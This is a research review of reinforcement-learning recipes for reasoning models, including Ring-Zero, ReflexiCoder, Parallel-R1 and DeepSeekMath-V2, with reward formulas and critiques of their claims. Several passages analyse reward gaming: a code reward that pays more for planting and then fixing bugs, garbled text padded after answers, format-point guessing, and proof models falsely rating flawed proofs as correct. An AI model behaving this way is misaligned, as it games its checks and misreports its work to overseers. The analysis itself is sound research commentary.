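In *Ring-Zero*, a study from July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues applied zero RL to two models from one family, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. They report that the smaller model needed a hand-designed reward to guide it towards structured formatting and self-verification, while the larger one developed both without that reward. Most of the team works at Renmin University of China or at Ant Group, which developed the models.

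### Two base models and four stages

Both base models are mixtures of experts. Ling-2.5-flash-Base has 104 billion total parameters and uses 7.4 billion of them for each token. Ling-2.5-1T-Base has one trillion and uses 63 billion. The smaller model's active parameter count is close to that of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter dense models in SimpleRL-Zoo.

The reward has the same two parts as R1-Zero's:

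$$r=r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{format}},\qquad r_{\text{accuracy}},\,r_{\text{format}}\in\{0,1\}$$

For the easier, early problems, a program compared the model's answer with the reference answer. Later problems had answers that could take several valid forms, so another language model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, compared the model's answers with the reference answers. DeepSeek-AI had avoided using language models as judges for R1-Zero because of reward hacking.

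The training had four stages:

1. First-stage RL started from the base model, with 16 rollouts per question. The length limit doubled every 800 steps, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Every token counted equally in the loss, and there was a weak KL penalty.
2. For self-distillation, the team sampled several solutions per question from the first-stage model, kept the shortest correct one and had the model cut any parts it judged redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these solutions.
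3. Second-stage RL continued from the fine-tuned model without a KL penalty. It averaged the loss within each answer.
4. Third-stage RL taught the model to work with a low, medium or high token budget, depending on an instruction placed before the question.

Only the first stage is zero RL in the strict sense, because by the third stage the model has already learned to imitate worked solutions, even if a version of the same model generated them.

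In the first stage, Tang and colleagues also used CISPO as the update rule instead of GRPO. GRPO's clip lets rare tokens become only slightly more likely at a time. CISPO limits how much weight a token can have but never drops it from the update. This is meant to help rare reasoning steps spread, which is the slowest part of the process in the illustration at the beginning.

### Accuracy at the two sizes

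The table shows single-try accuracy on two years of AIME and on the February 2026 round of HMMT, a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Base model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion | First-stage RL | 71.2 | 63.5 | 50.3 |
| 104 billion | Distillation | 86.2 | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| 1 trillion | First-stage RL | 89.1 | 83.3 | 66.2 |
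| 1 trillion | Self-distillation | 92.3 | 87.3 | 71.2 |
| 1 trillion | Second-stage RL | 93.5 | 91.6 | 78.1 |

The larger model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps of first-stage RL, while the smaller one reached 71.2% after 5,200. This is good evidence that the larger model learns faster and gets further with this recipe. Tang and colleagues make the stronger claim that massive capacity is "a fundamental prerequisite for effective zero RL". Their smaller model's result contradicts this, because it is about the same score that DeepSeek-AI first reported for R1-Zero.

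The gap between the two models grows from 17.9 points on AIME 2024 to 21.5 on the February 2025 round of HMMT, but shrinks to 15.9 on the February 2026 round, the hardest of the six tests that both models took. These results only partly support their claim that the gap widens on harder tests. The larger model makes 62% fewer errors than the smaller one on AIME 2024, but only 32% fewer on the February 2026 round of HMMT.

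Distillation narrows the gap between the two models. When the team fine-tuned the smaller base model on solutions from a first-stage model, it scored 86.2% on AIME 2024, 15 points more than it had reached through its own reinforcement learning. The paper does not name the teacher, but such a large gain suggests it was the trillion-parameter model. The larger model scored 92.3% after fine-tuning on first-stage solutions, so the gap is 6.1 points instead of 17.9. On the other two tests in the table, the gap falls by about half.

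Much of the first-stage gap therefore arose because the smaller model didn't find better solutions by sampling, even though a model with 104 billion parameters can evidently learn to produce them. The same was true of DeepSeek-AI's distilled models at smaller sizes. Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 of their model's solutions, and it reached 78.4%, more than the 104-billion-parameter model achieved through first-stage RL.

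### Discovery followed by sharpening

Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024, which rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single try kept climbing. They interpret this as a discovery phase, in which training activates ways of reasoning that were dormant after pretraining, followed by a sharpening phase, in which the model becomes more reliable at producing solutions it can already find.

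They offer this account to settle a dispute over whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities. According to the summary in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many tries, which suggests that training mainly brings out solutions the base model could already find. In a recent case reported in *What Broke & Why*, training raised the single-try accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points, but pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages correspond to 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

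*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards when it always chose its most likely next token. With 64 random samples per problem, the untrained model solved all 29. But a single sample was right 23.5% of the time, so we can infer little from this result about problems that a base model almost never solves.

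By contrast, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found real gains in pass@128, but only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems lay at the edge of what the model could do. This would explain why studies of ordinary mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, often find no such gain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that pass@256 improved more consistently when a teacher helped the model with a few problems it had never solved. Groups of attempts at those problems then contained both right and wrong answers, so reinforcement learning could take over. Because the teacher supplied the new ideas, this is not evidence that reward alone extends a model's abilities.

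Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited tries. A language model that samples from all possible tokens gives each one a nonzero probability. With unlimited tries it would eventually write any answer that fits within the length limit, so no training could extend the boundary. The dispute only makes sense for a limited number of tries, and then a problem can cross the boundary just because correct answers to it become less rare.

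This matters for the two phases, because one steady process could produce both curves. Suppose that a model starts by solving a problem once in 10,000 tries, and that training increases its odds of success tenfold at regular intervals:

| Tenfold increases so far | Correct on a single try | Correct at least once in 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 64% |
| 2 | 1% | over 99.9% |
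| 3 | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 91% | over 99.9% |

After two increases, pass@1024 is close to its maximum, even though the model still fails 99 out of 100 attempts. From then on, only single-try accuracy can visibly rise. A graph of these numbers would look like discovery followed by sharpening, although the training never changed.

The early rise in pass@1024 could also have happened simply because the model learned to give usable answers, as Mistral 24B may have done in SimpleRL-Zoo. Guessing matters too with so many tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

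Tang and colleagues are closer to the sceptics than the word "discovery" suggests. They write that what a model learned in pretraining sets a rigid upper bound that reinforcement learning cannot fundamentally exceed. During their discovery phase, training uncovers abilities that the model already had in some form, and most sceptics would accept that.

### Five behaviours in selected solutions

The evidence for emergent behaviour consists of solutions by the trillion-parameter model, which Tang and colleagues sort into five kinds:

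| Behaviour | What the model does | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Uses slang and expressions of feeling | "I might have a brain fart here" |
| Structured formatting | Divides the solution into numbered steps with headings | A probability problem worked in at least eight steps |
| Self-verification | Checks a result, for instance by a second method | The volume of liquid in a tank that lies on its side |
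| Parallel reasoning | Tries several approaches in one solution and compares them | A puzzle about a bride and a basket of roses |
| Context anxiety | Guesses instead of completing a long calculation | The number of triangles in a grid |

In the tank problem, the model actually checks its answer. The tank is 20 feet long and 8 feet across, and the liquid is 2 feet deep. The model calculates the volume by integration, then checks it against a standard formula. Both methods give 320π/3 − 80√3, or about 197 cubic feet, which is correct.

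Other examples are less impressive. In the rose puzzle, a bride stands at the entrance of a church and steps forward for each red rose and back for each white one, with ten of each colour in random order. The model's output first states that she enters the church when she is ten steps ahead. That would require all ten red roses to come first, which has a probability of 1 in 184,756. The output ends with an answer of 10/11 and a statement that several approaches support confidence in it. That answer is right if a single step ahead is enough, so the interpretation of the problem must have changed, but the published excerpt doesn't show where.

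One example of anthropomorphism is a passage headed "Genius Idea", with a plan to clear a 100 × 100 chessboard in two moves by flipping the colours of the first row and the first column. Those moves leave the other 9,801 squares unchanged.

The paper describes the five behaviours as optimal solutions that the model converged on. The slang does not seem like one, and Tang and colleagues themselves suspect that it comes from internet forums in the pretraining text. An outcome reward does not remove it, just as it did not stop R1-Zero from mixing languages.

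Headings can also make a solution look more careful than it is. The final step of one of the longer solutions in the appendix is called "Verification and result", but it only adds up the numbers from the previous step and does not check that the total is the smallest possible. Another solution, about merchants and market stalls, states that each group of connected stalls is an unbroken stretch of the line, but later relies on groups whose stalls are 86 places apart. Its final answer is right, so the reward would reinforce the false statement along with the rest of the solution.

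### Did size replace the hand-designed reward?

Tang and colleagues describe the extra reward in a single sentence. They write that they found it necessary for the 104-billion-parameter model, but that such techniques became "completely redundant" at a trillion parameters. They do not say what the reward measured, how many points it was worth or when they used it.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that its accuracy comparison used identical training configurations. If the smaller model had the extra reward in that comparison, the configurations differed, and the reward may have contributed to the accuracy gap. If it did not, the extra reward was used in another run whose results the paper leaves out. The second possibility seems more likely, since the paper says the reward consisted of accuracy and format throughout training.

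The paper also doesn't report how often either model showed the behaviours. Its appendices contain several models' solutions to one problem, the instructions for a language-model judge, and three more solutions by the trillion-parameter model, but no counts and no solutions by the smaller model. The judge compared how easy solutions to 90 AIME problems were to follow, but those solutions came from the trillion-parameter model and models from four other companies. Readers therefore can't tell whether the smaller model never checked its work, checked it less often, or checked it in a form the team did not like.

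Much smaller models, such as Mistral 24B in SimpleRL-Zoo and Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, have learned to verify their work without a reward for it. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the previous generation of Ling models, estimates that a version with 103 billion total and 6.1 billion active parameters performs at least as well as dense models of up to 40 billion. By that estimate, the smaller Ling model is effectively larger than Mistral 24B, even though only some of its parameters are active at a time. If it checked its work too little, its pretraining or the details of its training are more likely causes than a minimum size for verification.

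The base models had probably also been trained on a good deal of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. According to *Every Activation Boosted*, mathematics and code made up 32% of the Ling 2.0 pretraining data at first and 46% later. Another 600 billion tokens of mid-training then included written-out reasoning, which the Ling team added to "pre-activate" the model's abilities. SGLang's documentation page *Ling 2.5 1T* says that the pretraining data for Ling-2.5-1T grew from 20 to 29 trillion tokens. The new models probably had similar preparation, since Tang and colleagues also mention a mid-training phase. If both sizes had this preparation, it would not explain a difference between them, but it makes the claim that reasoning emerged "from scratch" hard to accept.

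The team also shaped the model's solutions more than its talk of redundant heuristics suggests. On AIME problems that all the compared models solved, the trillion-parameter model used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as the others. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the shortest correct solutions, after cutting redundant parts. They do not say which stage of training the published examples come from, so the examples' tidy structure may partly result from this fine-tuning.

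OpenAI made an earlier version of this argument in a 2025 paper on competitive programming. Its o1-ioi system relied on hand-built strategies for choosing which programs to submit to the International Olympiad in Informatics. The later o3 model was trained with more reinforcement learning and scored higher without those strategies. It had also learned to test its programs against simple brute-force versions. The paper gives scores for both approaches, whereas *Ring-Zero* does not compare scores with and without its extra reward. But OpenAI did not publish the models' sizes, so its result is about more training rather than more parameters.

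### Why a model guesses near the limit

In the example of context anxiety, the model has to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal. It starts a systematic count, then refers to "the time I've invested", announces an educated guess and answers 20. The correct answer is 110. Every triangle has one horizontal side, one vertical side and one side on the diagonal. There are 11 × 11 = 121 ways to choose the horizontal and vertical lines, but 11 of these pairs meet on the diagonal and form no triangle.

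Tang and colleagues list this among the larger model's advanced behaviours, though they acknowledge that it is a flaw. They explain that a badly formatted answer earns nothing, whereas a guess may be right. The incentive is stronger than that, because a properly formatted guess earns the format point even when it is wrong.

Let *p* be the chance that a guess is right, *q* the chance of finishing in time if the model carries on, and *a* the chance that a finished answer is right. A guess has an expected reward of 1 + *p*, and carrying on has one of *q*(1 + *a*). Carrying on is better only if

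$$q>\frac{1+p}{1+a}.$$

If a guess has a 5% chance of being correct and a finished answer has an 80% chance, the model should continue only if it is at least 58% likely to finish. Without the format point, the threshold would be *p*/*a*, or about 6%. A format reward combined with a length limit therefore encourages early guessing in a model of any size, provided it can roughly tell how much room is left. Showing that early guessing depends on size would require counting how often each model does it.

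In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) use the same name for a different problem, in which a model gives up with plenty of tokens left. They gave six reasoning models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. The longest versions take 4,095 moves, which fits within the models' limits. A panel of language models then sorted the failures by whether the model said the task was too long or tried it and got it wrong.

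| Model | Share of failures in which it gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Models that complained about length overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues more than halved the problem by fine-tuning on solutions without such complaints. In their results, larger models did not always give up more often. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, gave up less often than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. A model that gives up too soon has misjudged its budget, but guessing just before the limit can be the best choice under Ring-Zero's reward.

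### A strict format rule that helped

Tang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of the training at a time. They ran all of them on the 104-billion-parameter model to save computation, but they also use the results to justify the design of the trillion-parameter run. This assumes that the effects are the same at both sizes.

The first of these experiments compared two format rules. The looser one required a pair of tags around the reasoning, with the answer after it. Under this rule, the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer, so its responses grew much longer while the reward stayed flat. The stricter rule required a second pair of tags around the answer, and the model had to stop right after them, which ended the runaway growth.

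In SimpleRL-Zoo, by contrast, a strict format rule harmed training. The obvious explanation is that its penalty was harsher, but that may be wrong. Tang and colleagues write that under the strict rule, only properly finished answers receive any credit. Taken literally, this gives the following rewards:

| Answer | SimpleRL-Zoo with penalty | Ring-Zero with strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 1 | 2 |
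| Wrong, right format | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong format, correct or not | −1 | 0 |

The Ring-Zero rewards are all exactly one point higher. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the two schemes produce identical advantages. (If a correct answer in the wrong format kept its accuracy point, as the formula for the reward suggests, Ring-Zero's scheme would be milder.)

The different outcomes would then have to come from the models and from what each rule required. Llama-3.1-8B, whose training collapsed in SimpleRL-Zoo, had trouble following the format, so many correct solutions were penalised. A missing box is also harmless in itself, whereas an answer that never ends is a real fault, which the looser rule had allowed in the Ling model. Once a model follows the rule almost every time, the format points stop mattering, as they probably did for R1-Zero. A strict rule is therefore most useful when the model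 can already follow it and would otherwise exploit what it forbids.

### Length inertia

Weighting every token equally in the loss made the 104-billion-parameter model's solutions much longer, while averaging the loss within each answer kept their length flat. This seems to be the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found, since their Dr. GRPO stops dividing the loss by answer length to keep wrong answers short. Tang and colleagues also leave out this division, but they do so to encourage long reasoning.

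The two accounts are partly compatible. Without the division, a 1,000-token answer pushes the model ten times as hard as a 100-token one, towards that answer if it is correct and away from it if it is wrong. Weighting tokens equally therefore strengthens any existing link between length and success. A base model that writes short answers probably does better when it writes more, so length grows. Liu and colleagues also saw answers lengthen at first under Dr. GRPO, while the reward was rising.

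However, they saw the same early growth with averaging, while Tang and colleagues did not. This difference remains unexplained, though the studies used different update rules and very different models, from 1.5 to 104 billion parameters. At the least, *Ring-Zero*'s claim that equal weighting is "essential" for starting long reasoning does not hold for every model.

Tang and colleagues found that solutions kept getting longer even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, which they call length inertia. Doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely increased the reward. They explain length inertia as a shortcut in which the model learns that using more tokens is a safe way to collect reward, although an answer earns at most two points however long it is.

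A simpler explanation is that nothing in training limits response length on easy questions. When all 16 rollouts are correct and well formatted, every advantage is zero, so the question provides no signal that favours shorter answers. The tendency to write longer answers, learned on harder questions, can then carry over to easy ones because the same parameters produce both. Tang and colleagues also warn that too many easy problems stall training, and report that 67.6% of the problems in a natural collection need no more than 4,000 tokens. Zero advantages would explain the stalling too.

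### Faster learning and sudden collapse

Tang and colleagues compared CISPO with DAPO and ordinary GRPO on the same problems. CISPO learned fastest and GRPO slowest. CISPO and DAPO also reduced the share of groups with no correct answer more quickly than GRPO did. The faster methods were less stable, and CISPO was the most likely to collapse.

Training can collapse partly because one program samples the answers and another trains on them, and rounding makes the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Updates that amplify rare tokens also amplify these differences. With the usual calculation of the ratio ρ, training collapsed within about 800 steps. It stayed stable when the team took the current model's probabilities in ρ from the training program.

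The KL penalty was just as important in this setting. Without it, the gap between the two programs kept growing, the model's output became much less varied and the reward crashed. Yet Open-Reasoner-Zero and JustRL trained successfully without any KL penalty, and removing it changed little in *Echo Chamber*. Tang and colleagues also dropped it after self-distillation had made the gap much smaller. The penalty appears to compensate for an aggressive update rule and mismatched software, so other recipes may not need it.

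## Rewarding self-checking and parallel attempts directly

Tang and colleagues say that hand-designed rewards for better thinking become redundant at a trillion parameters, but they did not publish the reward they used at 104 billion. Other groups have described their rewards in detail, for models from 0.6 billion parameters up to some of the largest. These directly reward a specific behaviour, whereas length and format rewards affect reasoning only indirectly.

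### A reward for correcting code at several sizes

In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to write a program, reflect on it and submit a revised version. The prompt describes these steps and allows up to five versions. The Qwen3 model that Jiang and colleagues started from already wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning per task, so their method is not zero RL, although they compare it to R1-Zero's.

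Automatic tests give each version a score between 0 and 1. The reward for a whole answer with *n* reflections has four components:

- *F* (format) is 1 if the reasoning, programs and reflections appear in the required order, and 0 otherwise.
- *P* (number of reflections) is 1 for up to five reflections and then falls, to about 0.78 for six.
- *R* (trajectory) is 1 if the last version passes every test. It gains up to half a point if the versions improve, and loses up to half a point if they get worse or stay wrong.
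- *E* (efficiency) is 1/*n* if the last version passes every test, plus the rise in score from the first version to the last, divided by *n* − 1 (or by 1 if there is only one reflection).

$$\text{Reward}=F\,\big[P\,(0.5R+E)+1\big]$$

The next table applies this formula to five short sequences, assuming that each version passes either all tests or none.

| Versions in order | *R* | *E* | Reward |
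|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.75 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 1.05 | 1.50 | 3.02 |
| Right, right | 1.03 | 1.00 | 2.51 |
| Wrong, wrong | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Right, wrong | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.25 |

Jiang and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward when a model writes a faulty program and then repairs it, although they write that the highest reward goes to answers whose first version is already correct. The formula therefore creates an incentive to plant bugs. The published accuracy scores do not separate first versions from revised ones, so they can't show whether any model learned to do this.

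At least one published correction fixes a real error. The task is to count stretches of an array in which the numbers keep rising after the second is doubled, the third multiplied by four, and so on. The first program also accepts equal values, so it would count a 2 followed by a 1, even though doubling the 1 only gives 2. The reflection identifies this mistake, and the second version corrects it.

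The study is a rare case of one behaviour-specific reward applied across model sizes. Jiang and colleagues plotted each component during training and describe the curves as follows:

| Component | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 to 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Falls after early training and stays negative | Rises and stays positive, slightly higher and steadier at 8 and 14 billion |
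| Efficiency | Low throughout | Levels off at a clearly higher value |
| Number of reflections | Keeps rising and ends highest | Rises quickly, then levels off lower |
| Format | Ends highest | Rises quickly, then levels off |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model's efficiency levelled off in between. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough capacity to learn to correct itself, and that larger models learn earlier when to stop.

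The trajectory result is good evidence that the same reward has different effects at different model sizes. The paper's suggestion that reflection made the smallest model's programs worse is less clearly supported. A wrong program that stays wrong scores −0.5, so a model that never made a program worse would still have a negative average if it solved fewer than about a third of the problems. Many of the training problems come from programming competitions, which are hard for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. As with *TinyZero*, the failure could be due to a low success rate as much as an inability to reflect. But the fall after early training suggests that something got worse.

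The claim about stopping is weaker. The smallest model ended with the best score for its number of reflections, but a model that keeps to five versions makes at most four reflections and so never incurs the penalty. The finished 8-billion-parameter model reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval tasks and on 1,139 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. About 63% of its final BigCodeBench programs failed, so it was stopping after one reflection whether or not the program worked. This looks more like a fixed habit than a judgement about when to stop. The efficiency component encourages the habit, because a second reflection halves the 1/*n* term.

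Most of the improvement appears even when the model does not reflect. Without the special prompt, the trained model gives a single answer and scores 52.2% on LiveCodeBench, up from 37.8% before training. With the prompt and one reflection, it scores 54.1%, so the reflection itself adds little. Training on reflection may have improved the first attempt.

Still, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.2 points higher on average across three harder tests with the designed reward than with a pass-or-fail reward. Removing the bonus for improvement between versions lowered the model's LiveCodeBench score to 39.2%, and removing the efficiency component lowered it to 42.4%. Removing the penalty for too many reflections left the score almost unchanged at 52.1%.

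Gains grew with model size, but at the other sizes Jiang and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so the gains might have grown just as much with a pass-or-fail reward. All the models belong to one family, and the tests mostly use Python.

### Several lines of reasoning at once

Base models sometimes check their work before any reinforcement learning, so an outcome reward can reinforce that behaviour. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B-Base) a behaviour that the base model never showed. It learned to open a block in its solution, write several separate attempts inside it, summarise them and continue.

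Zheng and colleagues first taught the layout by imitation, using examples written by a distilled model with 8 billion parameters. That model produced the right layout for 83.7% of the GSM8K problems but for none of the harder competition problems, so they used only the easy problems for imitation and left the hard ones to reinforcement learning.

They then compared three reward schemes on a version of the network in which the attempts cannot see each other. One rewarded only correct answers, and another directly rewarded parallel blocks. The third alternated between two rewards in windows of ten steps. For eight steps it rewarded only correctness, and for the other two it gave 1.2 points for a correct answer with a parallel block, 1 for a correct answer without one, and −1 for anything else.

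| Reward | Answers with parallel blocks | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 13.6% | 47.1 |
| Parallel blocks | 80.3% | 43.5 |
| Alternating | 63.0% | 46.8 |

After imitation, 95.6% of answers had contained such a block, so the outcome reward had plenty of parallel attempts to reinforce, but they became much rarer. The illustration at the beginning predicts this for a habit that does not raise the success rate.

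The alternating reward kept the behaviour common with a bonus of only 0.2 points in a fifth of the steps. As with DeepSeek-AI's language reward, GRPO magnifies a small bonus when nothing else separates the answers, so the bonus matters most on questions that the model already answers correctly. If all eight answers are correct and four contain a parallel block, the advantages are +1 for answers with a block and −1 for those without. If four of the eight are wrong and half of the correct ones contain a block, the advantages are about +1.09 for correct answers with a block, +0.90 for correct answers without one, and −1.00 for wrong answers.

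The comparison shows that a reward can change the frequency of a reasoning behaviour more than fourfold with little effect on average accuracy. Directly rewarding parallel blocks alone made the model less accurate.

A second recipe left the network unchanged. It first rewarded only answers that were correct and contained a block, and then rewarded correctness alone. The model averaged 48.9, compared with 45.1 for GRPO without the parallel training. Some of this gain may come from imitating the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions, which the comparison model had not done.

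As training went on, the parallel blocks moved towards the end of the solutions. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploring methods to checking an answer in several ways. This is plausible because an attempt made after the model has found an answer is less likely to disrupt the solution. Their evidence is the average position of the blocks and two example solutions.

They also tried using the alternating reward for 200 steps and then rewarding only correctness. Parallel blocks became rarer, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked at 25.6%, compared with 19.0% for the alternating reward in the main experiment. They conclude that a temporary bonus helps the model to explore. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems, and the 25.6% is the highest point on a fluctuating curve.

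### Learning to judge answers

Training can also reward a model for checking answers without rewarding it for solving problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models answer mathematics problems, and a program marked the answers as right or wrong. Each model then received a problem and one of its own answers to it, and earned a reward only if it correctly judged whether the answer was right. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model could not succeed by approving every answer.

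The next table compares this training with ordinary training on correct answers. The last column shows how accurately the models judged solutions written by a distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

| Parameters | Reward for | Average accuracy on six tests | Tokens per answer | Accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Correct answers | 20.2 | 1,604 | 46.0 |
| 1.5 billion | Correct judgements | 21.7 | 1,227 | 62.3 |
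| 3 billion | Correct answers | 28.5 | 3,273 | 55.2 |
| 3 billion | Correct judgements | 29.5 | 1,936 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | Correct answers | 38.9 | 4,458 | 68.8 |
| 7 billion | Correct judgements | 38.4 | 1,152 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and gave shorter answers. This result is modest, because training models to solve problems achieved little here. On MATH-500, with a majority vote over several answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve problems and 55.2% after training to judge answers. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to solve problems scored 70.9% on single attempts, well below the 78.2% that SimpleRL-Zoo reached from a base model of the same size.

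A test with planted mistakes gives better evidence that judging helps a model solve problems. GPT-4.1 inserted errors into the first steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue from there. The model trained on judgements reached the right answer more often than the untrained model or the one trained on answers. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave average scores of 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 at the three model sizes, each higher than the score from training on answers alone.

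The last column of the table shows that rewarding judgements instead of answers improved judging less in larger models, by 16.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 10.5 at 3 billion and 0.7 at 7 billion. If this trend continued, an explicit reward for judging mathematics answers would soon be unnecessary, much as Tang and colleagues claim. But the trend is based on three models from one family, and Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test larger ones.

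*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives reason for more caution. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies in mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. It also trained one copy on all five together and combined the specialists into further models. Each model judged its own solutions, seeing either the final answer alone or the full reasoning. Models that performed better tended to be better at judging from the final answer alone (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging from the full reasoning (−0.53).

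The first correlation may be partly automatic. A judge that approves every answer is right whenever the answer is correct, so its score rises with performance even if it has learned nothing about judging. The second correlation depends heavily on the copy trained on all five subjects, whose average score for judging full solutions was 58.1, compared with 83.3 before reinforcement learning. The published averages give a correlation of about −0.5 for all nine models but only −0.35 without that copy.

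Its largest drop was in judging instruction following, from 72.3 to 27.5. A chain of thought may state that the answer has exactly three bullet points when it has four, and a judge that relies on that statement will miss the error. The mathematics specialist, however, became slightly better at judging full mathematics solutions (from 91.8 to 93.8), and the tool-use specialist improved in every subject. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that tool use teaches a model to monitor its work because the model has to respond to the result of each action. A model's answers can therefore improve while its ability to check full solutions gets worse, depending on what it is trained to do.

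### Why a very large model still got a reward for judging proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek-AI trained *DeepSeekMath-V2* to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. The model is built on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base, a successor to the 671-billion-parameter base of R1-Zero. The researchers argue that rewarding final answers is not enough, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning and many proofs have no final answer to check. They also found that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

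They began by training a verifier, a language model that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Mathematicians scored a set of proofs for comparison. If the true score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

provided that its report has the right format.

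Under this reward, a verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof deserving 0.5 earns the full point even if the error it describes does not exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed problems are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented error could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed equally accurate. They used the same meta-verifier for the reward and the evaluation, so an independent judge might have found a smaller improvement.

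The proof-writing model had a similar weakness. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore made its assessment part of the reward:

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the model's own score, and *m* is the rating of its assessment. An answer in the wrong format receives no reward.

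| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Rating of the assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

A flawed proof with an accurate assessment gets a higher reward than the same proof with a false claim of success, but always a lower one than a correct proof. The extra term also provides a training signal when every proof fails. If all 16 proofs in a group score 0 and four come with an accurate assessment, those four receive an advantage of +1.73.

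As the model improved, its errors became harder for people to find. The researchers used the verifier to generate many reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier to check the problems those reports listed. A proof received a low score if enough reports contained confirmed problems, and a score of 1 if none did. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely.

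The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The results required a large search. It began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reports on each proof, and continued for up to 16 rounds of revision.

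In a smaller test, the model revised its proofs until it gave itself full marks or reached the limit of eight versions. Its own verifier scored the results. More revisions led to higher average scores, and the proofs that the model rated highest scored above the average. Shao, Luo and colleagues do not compare the model with one trained on proof scores alone, so the contribution of the self-assessment reward is unknown.

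### Does the difference lie in the task?

The proof model shows that size did not make designed rewards unnecessary in general. Part of its reward is needed at any model size, because a proof has to be judged when there is no answer to match. This part does not contradict Tang and colleagues, whose problems had reference answers.

The reward for self-assessment is a harder case for their claim, because the verifier's score could have served as the whole reward. Final-answer training does little to reward accurate self-assessment, since a false "this is correct" lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer. In this respect the task does explain much of the difference. But rewarding proof scores alone might also have taught the model to find gaps in its proofs, since closing them raises the score. No published run tests this at that model size.

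Programming lies between the two. Tests can score a program automatically, yet Jiang and colleagues' designed reward still beat a pass-or-fail reward for a model with 8 billion parameters. Other rewards can therefore help even when an automatic check is available, at least for a model of that size.

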